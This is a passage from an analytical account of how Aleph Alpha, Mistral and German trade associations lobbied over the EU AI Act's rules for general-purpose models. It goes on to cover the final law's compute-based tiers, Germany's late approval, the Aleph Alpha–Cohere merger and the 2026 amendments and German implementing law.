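After the public hearing, most of the company's contact with the government was not public. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings that Aleph Alpha had with ministers and state secretaries, including Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Wissing, between June and November 2023. In August the government invited Andrulis to its cabinet retreat at Meseberg, where he met all the ministers.

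On 17 August, Aleph Alpha made its first entry in the German lobby register. It listed the AI Act, the government's AI strategy and support for start-ups among its interests, and described its work as informing members of parliament, ministry staff and members of the government about technological developments (Bundestag, 2023). The company registered about two months after the start of the period in which the 12 meetings took place. This alone does not show a breach, since the duty to register depended on how regular and extensive a company's contacts were.

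Aleph Alpha spent little on lobbying. For 2023 it declared between €30,001 and €40,000 and the equivalent of 0.35 full-time staff, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Microsoft declares at least €7 million a year for lobbying in Brussels, according to *EU-Lobbyreport 2024*, published by the German watchdog LobbyControl (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024). Aleph Alpha's access to the government is better explained by a pattern Katzemich and colleagues describe, in which governments favour "national champions", as earlier German governments did with carmakers and chemical companies. Because a few large countries can block a law in the Council, a company that convinces one of their governments gains considerable influence over EU law.

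LobbyControl also obtained Aleph Alpha's lobby papers, and on 29 January 2024 it wrote about the company's closeness to the government. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's summary of the papers, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only the application of AI models, not the models themselves. This demand was simpler and broader than the one Andrulis had made in May, when he still discussed what developers should tell their customers.

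In October, French, German and Italian officials met representatives of the technology industry to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Habeck said afterwards, "We need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI." Corporate Europe Observatory thought he sounded like a spokesman for the industry and called the meeting the culmination of a lobbying offensive. Taken literally, though, Habeck was asking for lighter rules for general-purpose AI rather than no rules. The three governments also had good reasons to discuss industrial policy, whatever Aleph Alpha wanted.

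The French start-up Mistral AI, which had 22 employees, had similar access. It was founded in April 2023 and met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, little more than two months later. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been President Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs, and the French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. While still in office in 2022, he had said "we need more regulation", but in 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

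### Bitkom and the German AI Association

Aleph Alpha also belonged to two trade associations that lobbied in Berlin. Bitkom represents the whole digital industry, including the German subsidiaries of Microsoft and Google, while the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) mainly represents AI start-ups. Both wanted rules that left room for innovation, but their priorities differed.

Bitkom addressed the negotiators directly in a position paper, *AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on General Purpose AI, Foundation Models & Generative AI*. It backed the three governments' proposal, but its broad membership makes it hard to treat that backing as support for European developers in particular. An exemption for foundation models would have spared OpenAI and Google as well as Aleph Alpha. It would have helped Aleph Alpha catch up only to the extent that compliance costs burdened it more than its larger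 rivals.

The KI Bundesverband had approached the economics ministry about investment before the dispute over Article 28b began. The ministry had helped fund the association's feasibility study for LEAM, a plan for large European AI models. The study recommended that the state coordinate the models' development and help finance it. At the video conference on 20 April, the association opened the discussion with a five-minute talk on the economic potential of large models. The ministry was still examining the recommendations and doubted that it had the money.

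The study's figures on American and Chinese dominance appeared in the BMWK briefing in April. The Bundestag committee used nearly the same figures in its question to Andrulis in May, and Reinhard Brandl quoted the study's figures in the committee in November. An industry association had therefore helped to shape how politicians described the problem before anyone discussed the wording of the law. But the ministry had helped pay for the study, so it is hard to say whether the association was persuading the ministry or the other way round.

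In January 2024, when the German government hesitated to approve the final text, the KI Bundesverband (2024) urged caution. It criticised parts of the law, especially its definition of AI, but asked whether the law's failure might do more damage. If it failed, the European elections and the appointment of a new Commission could leave companies in ordinary industries uncertain for months about introducing AI products. For start-ups selling to such companies, a flawed law could be better than a long wait. Bitkom had taken its position in November, when negotiators could still change the text, so timing may explain some of the difference between the two associations.

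### Did the start-ups tip the scales?

On 12 March 2024, the day before the European Parliament's final vote, LobbyControl, Corporate Europe Observatory and the French Observatoire des Multinationales presented their research on the lobbying. In a joint press release, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and its partners blamed one-sided corporate influence for the light treatment of general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory also argued in an article that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". All three groups are campaigning organisations, and LobbyControl describes itself in its *Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) as an association that uses campaigns to press for political change. Their documents may be sound, but the claim about tipping the scales goes further than a list of meetings, because it implies that France and Germany would have accepted stricter rules without these two companies.

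The access was certainly unusual for such a young company. It is harder to judge whether it was unusual for a company the government considered important, because Germany does not publish its ministers' meetings with lobbyists. Germany's ambassador to the EU and the deputy did publish 113 meetings with lobby groups between late 2019 and February 2024. Katzemich and colleagues calculated that companies and their associations took part in 83 percent of them, and NGOs in about 5 percent. Critics of the industry also lobbied in Berlin. Daniel Privitera's centre, KIRA, pressed for binding transparency and testing duties for developers of general-purpose AI, according to its entry in the lobby register. No one has reported that the centre was a guest at Meseberg.

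The timing is also consistent with lobbying having influenced the government. Parliament adopted its rules in June, the meetings followed, and by November the German government was among the leading opponents of those rules. But anyone with an interest in foundation models would have asked for a meeting during this period. Aleph Alpha was also raising money and selling software to public authorities, so the 12 meetings may not all have been about the AI Act.

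The similarity in wording is weak evidence of Aleph Alpha's influence. The company's distinction between applications and models is also the basis of the three governments' paper, but Microsoft and OpenAI had argued for it earlier, and Corporate Europe Observatory itself calls it a Big Tech talking point. The distinction was also close to the Commission's original design of 2021. A German official could have learned it from any of these sources or from the draft law.

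A distinctive phrase or unusual demand that appeared first in a company's paper and then in a government's would be better evidence. Katzemich and colleagues describe much closer contact during the dispute over the EU's supply chain law. The chief lobbyist of Danish industry told a ministry official that he could not remember reading a government contribution with greater pleasure, and the official replied that he had expected as much. Corporate Europe Observatory's article quotes no such exchange between Aleph Alpha and a German ministry. The closest example is from France, where Stanislas Polu, founder of the start-up Dust, attended a dinner with Macron. Polu wrote that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a measure based on it the next.

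Ministers also had their own aims. Habeck raised AI with Germany's 40 largest listed companies on 21 February 2023, according to the ministry's invitation to the April conference, BMWK (2023). That was months before the first of the 12 meetings, and the April briefing already contained the whole argument about dependence and sovereignty. In another April memo, which Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, ministry officials recommended "making the BMWK visible" on AI because the media were covering it so widely. There were few German AI companies with which a minister could seek that visibility.

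The ministry's wish for a German developer does not fully explain why it came to oppose binding rules for all developers. The April briefing mentions the AI Act only in passing, as one of the requirements that firms would find harder to meet with models they did not control, and it does not call for exempting developers. A government worried about relying on American models could just as well have wanted strict duties for the companies that made them. The ministry's opposition emerged between April and November, and Aleph Alpha's lobbying could have influenced that change. Andrulis could give ministers a concrete example of what the rules might cost a German company, which neither Microsoft nor the text of the law could provide.

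The government did not adopt Aleph Alpha's position in full, since both Anna Christmann's remarks in the Bundestag committee and the joint paper kept some transparency duties for developers. Aleph Alpha most likely hardened a position that ministers already leaned towards, which would mean it had real influence, but less than Corporate Europe Observatory claims.

Corporate Europe Observatory's article includes no reply from the company or the ministries. In a statement of 12 December 2023, before the watchdogs published their findings, Aleph Alpha (2023) said that it "has always advocated a moderate regulatory approach". This describes Andrulis's statement to the Bundestag better than it describes the lobby papers. Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024) reports that in January 2024 he was still warning that the AI Act could divert founders'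 energy from innovation to compliance.

The ministries' internal drafts from June to November 2023 would show when the German position changed and what reasons officials gave. But the government does not publish the positions it takes in the Council's working groups, and freedom-of-information requests for them usually fail, according to Katzemich and colleagues.

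## What the final law required, and what happened afterwards

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, after a final session of about 36 hours. The deal included binding rules for AI models, which the three governments had opposed. But for most models, these rules were much lighter than the ones Parliament had adopted in June. The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for what the 2023 debate called a foundation model.

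### Two levels of duties

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law, sets out four duties for anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer who releases a model under a free, open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is one of the most powerful.

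The most powerful models carry what the law calls systemic risk, meaning that they could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, their providers must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law also requires them to test the models, including with simulated attacks, and to protect them against theft and hacking.

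The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A provider whose model is above it can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission calls 10^25 an initial threshold for catching the most advanced models and expects the group of models it covers to change over time.

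Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, until European standards replace it. The arrangement kept part of the three governments' idea, but it also addressed Philipp Hacker's objection that a company can abandon self-regulation at will. A company that leaves the code must still obey the law and show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties for models began on 2 August 2025, but the power to fine came only a year later. This gave developers something like the observation period the three governments had wanted, except that the law set its end date in advance and the Commission needed no new legislation to start imposing fines.

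### Two models under three sets of rules

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. About two of the six are used to calculate the model's prediction, and the other four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a company trains a commercial text model with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens:

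6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10^23 operations

This is about one twenty-fourth of the threshold for systemic risk, but it is still enough to make the model a general-purpose one. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, that category starts at 10^23 operations for models that generate language. A second company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the systemic-risk threshold.

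| | Parliament's text (June 2023) | Three-government paper (November 2023) | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller model** (4.2 × 10^23) | Show how it dealt with foreseeable risks; involve independent experts; document the model; disclose machine-made content; summarise copyrighted training data | Publish a model card; follow a code of conduct | Document the model; inform companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of training data |
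| **Larger model** (2.4 × 10^25) | The same | The same | All of the above, and notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| **If the company breaks the rules** | Fines | Publication of suspected violations; sanctions perhaps later | Fines, since August 2026 |

Companies with smaller models gained most from the change between June and December. Parliament's June text would have required them to look for risks and address them. The final law requires them to describe their models honestly, but its rules for models don't require them to remove a serious bias they disclose. Sandra Wachter's complaint about leaving every household to filter contaminated water therefore still applies to these models.

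The three governments lost on nearly every point concerning the larger model. They had rejected two tiers, statutory duties beyond the model card and early sanctions, but the law contains all three. The larger model would have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in Spain's November proposal, but negotiators chose a stricter one. Hacker's preferred threshold of 10^24 would have covered more models, though not the smaller one in this example.

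In one respect, the final law requires less openness than the governments proposed, since they wanted model cards to be public. Under the law, developers must give technical documentation to the authorities on request and separate information to business customers. They only have to publish the summary of training data.

Because the threshold is based on training computation, the company whose model has 70 billion parameters could cross it by training the same model on 24 trillion tokens instead of one trillion. Longer training usually makes a model better, but a developer that achieves the same ability with less computation stays in the lower class. Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag's digital committee, raised this problem days after the deal. He noted a trend towards smaller models and asked whether the law could have classified models by how they are used instead. Franziska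 Brantner of the economics ministry replied that other criteria, such as the number of users, might count as well. This is possible because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

### Who thought they had won

Brantner told the committee on 13 December that the joint paper had made a very noticeable difference, according to the minutes, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023). She said that for models without systemic risk, the deal matched Germany's proposal of transparency duties that companies would meet through codes of practice and later through standards. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry agreed that the initiative had left one area less regulated than Parliament had planned.

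The opposition was more critical. Reinhard Brandl thought the deal left out large parts of the paper. His CDU colleague Thomas Jarzombek called the result the "worst of both worlds", because it burdened models with bureaucracy and still allowed some biometric surveillance.

Brantner has a good case on ordinary models, as the table shows, but she made the government's position sound more consistent than it had been. She welcomed the two-tier approach, which the government had expressly opposed in the joint paper. She also said Germany had never wanted to keep models out of the regulation altogether. That fits what Anna Christmann told the same committee in November, but it fits the paper only if the model card was meant to be a legal duty, which is unclear from the text. Brantner was stricter than the final law on open-source models, saying the government was critical of their exemption.

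Corporate Europe Observatory came to a similar conclusion about the result, which it disliked. The group wrote that negotiators had deleted most of the binding obligations Parliament wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights, leaving only transparency rules for most models. It added that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold, though Brantner had heard that Google's Gemini was above it too. Either way, few models were in the upper tier at first, so the deal looked weaker in early 2024 than it does now that training runs have grown.

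Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha as calling the current version of the AI Act "fine" after "significant improvements on the finish line". In MLex's *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*, he called earlier drafts "much worse", though he expected compliance costs to hurt. The law kept the documentation and copyright duties he had criticised in May 2023, but for ordinary models it dropped the broad duty to deal with foreseeable risks, which he had also criticised. His relief makes sense, but it doesn't show that his lobbying caused the change.

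Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, called the law "perfectly manageable" and objected mainly to disclosing business secrets. In February 2024 his company announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft was investing €15 million and would train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had been planning this during the negotiations, when Mistral was warning that the law would make a sovereign European AI industry impossible. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The investment was small, and a start-up has to get computing power from somewhere, but the deal shows that a European developer can escape strict rules and still depend on an American company.

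### Germany hesitates, then agrees

A trilogue deal still needs approval from the member states and the full Parliament. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, was noticeably less enthusiastic about the deal than Brantner when he spoke to the same committee on the same day. He said he could not judge the result because there was no written text yet, and he did not want to speculate because people would then accuse him of wanting to reject the compromise. He also repeated his warning from Jena against too much regulation.

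Brandl told Wissing that the digital ministry seemed to have played no part in the negotiations. Wissing disagreed and said he had personally proposed the G7 code of conduct for AI developers to prepare the ground for the AI Act. Meyer-Cabri said the whole government had agreed on the joint paper after the three economics ministers met in Rome.

The German government was still undecided in January 2024. Abstaining would in effect have counted as a vote against, and France had not committed either. Meyer-Cabri had told the committee that if Parliament did not vote by April, the law would have to wait until after the European elections. On 30 January Wissing announced that Germany would agree, and on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the text. Parliament approved it on 13 March, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

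By then, the threat to block the law had already led to lighter rules for ordinary models, which Brantner had just presented as a success. Rejecting the final text would have meant giving up those rules, with no guarantee that a new Parliament would offer them again.

### Aleph Alpha after the deal

Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models in 2024. In September of that year, Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough for a business. The company turned to software that helps firms and public authorities use AI, including other developers' models.

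This change also determined how Aleph Alpha handled the EU's code of practice, which came out in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Aleph Alpha told the Commission on 28 July that it would sign only the first two (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*). It left out the safety chapter because that chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which the company no longer planned to build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed the code.

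On 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses and governments. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI giants* (Soltys, 2026). The deal still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed it, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026). *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a reported value of $20 billion, most of which must be Cohere's. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (CFi.CN, 2026), from a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the terms and reports that Cohere had reached annual recurring revenue of $240 million.

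According to the same account, the Schwarz Group, which helped lead Aleph Alpha's 2023 funding round, will invest €500 million and supply computing power from its cloud business. Heidelberg will remain as a research office. In its announcement, Cohere (2026) promised to keep investing in both home countries and mentioned governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty.

Lighter rules had little chance to protect Aleph Alpha, because the company gave up on the largest models about a year before any of the law's duties for models applied. The prospect of regulation could still have influenced that decision, since Andrulis had said in 2023 that it was putting off investors. But months before the company changed course, he had said the final law was fine. The likelier reason is that Aleph Alpha had far less money than OpenAI. If complying with Parliament's text cost as little as the Future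 Society estimated, even a complete exemption would not have closed that gap.

Mistral is the better example for defenders of the joint paper. It kept building large models and, according to CFi.CN, raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Parliament's version of the law might have slowed it down in 2024, when it was small. But Mistral grew under a law with binding duties and fines for developers, which went further than the three governments had wanted.

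The merger also changes what Germany can mean by sovereignty. Customers can run Cohere's models on their own computers, and a German company will provide much of the computing power. That gives German users a good deal of control, but the merged company is not the independent national developer the economics ministry hoped for in 2023. The AI Act will apply to the company wherever its management is based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. An exemption for all model developers was partly meant to help the German company in the merger, and would have remained in force after that company lost its independence.

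### The rules for uses come later

On 18 November 2025, two years to the day after the joint paper, Germany and France held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron attended, and the two governments called for a twelve-month delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. The next day, the Commission proposed changes to the law as part of a wider package on digital rules. It had obviously prepared them before the summit, so the summit could at most have added political support.

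Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part within eight months. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI safety components in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Medium-sized companies get some of the relief previously reserved for small ones. Employers must support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it.

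The amendments also made the law stricter in places. They ban AI systems for creating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained power over some products that model developers build themselves, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

In 2023 the three governments had asked for rules for uses of AI and codes of conduct for models. By late 2026 almost the reverse had happened. The duties for models applied and the Commission could enforce them with fines, while companies using AI to select job applicants had another year before most of the high-risk rules began. Nobody planned this outcome. It came about because the model rules were short and already in force, while the high-risk rules depended on technical standards that were not ready.

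The delay also counts against Wissing's idea of letting standards bodies regulate models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among the reasons why the burden on companies was heavier than expected. In December 2023, Brantner had already told the committee that much of the work now lay with the standards bodies, and that reaching consensus among companies, consumers and other groups from many countries would not be easy. Standards may still be the best way to describe a good test, but in this case the standards bodies took longer than the legislators.

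The rest of the Commission's package, which covers data protection, cybersecurity and access to data, was still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect.

### Germany's own law

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each government had to appoint authorities to enforce it by August 2025. Germany was among the countries that were slow to do so. The German cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 and promised to apply the European rules "in a maximally innovation-friendly way" (quoted in longform.social, *Germany greenlights the EU AI Act, triggering countdown for enterprise compliance*, 2026). The KI Bundesverband (2026) broadly welcomed the draft, especially the single contact point for start-ups, but asked for changes to avoid bureaucracy and disadvantages for Germany as a business location.

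The Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, consented on 10 July. The law took effect on 29 July 2026. It adds no duties for companies beyond those in the AI Act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The main supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. It handles complaints, coordinates the other authorities and will run a test environment where companies, especially small ones, can try out AI systems under supervision (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

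Financial supervisors, the states and several other bodies keep their own responsibilities. Simmons & Simmons point out that the law has no binding procedure for cases in which two authorities interpret the AI Act differently. Companies may therefore still get conflicting answers. The law also provides no fines against public bodies, although the AI Act arguably requires some. When the Commission's power to fine model developers began on 2 August, Ralf Wintergerst complained in Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026) that too many questions remained open.

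The German law names many authorities, but they mainly deal with the products that companies build on general-purpose models. The Commission supervises the models itself, so the German law has limited bearing on the 2023 dispute.
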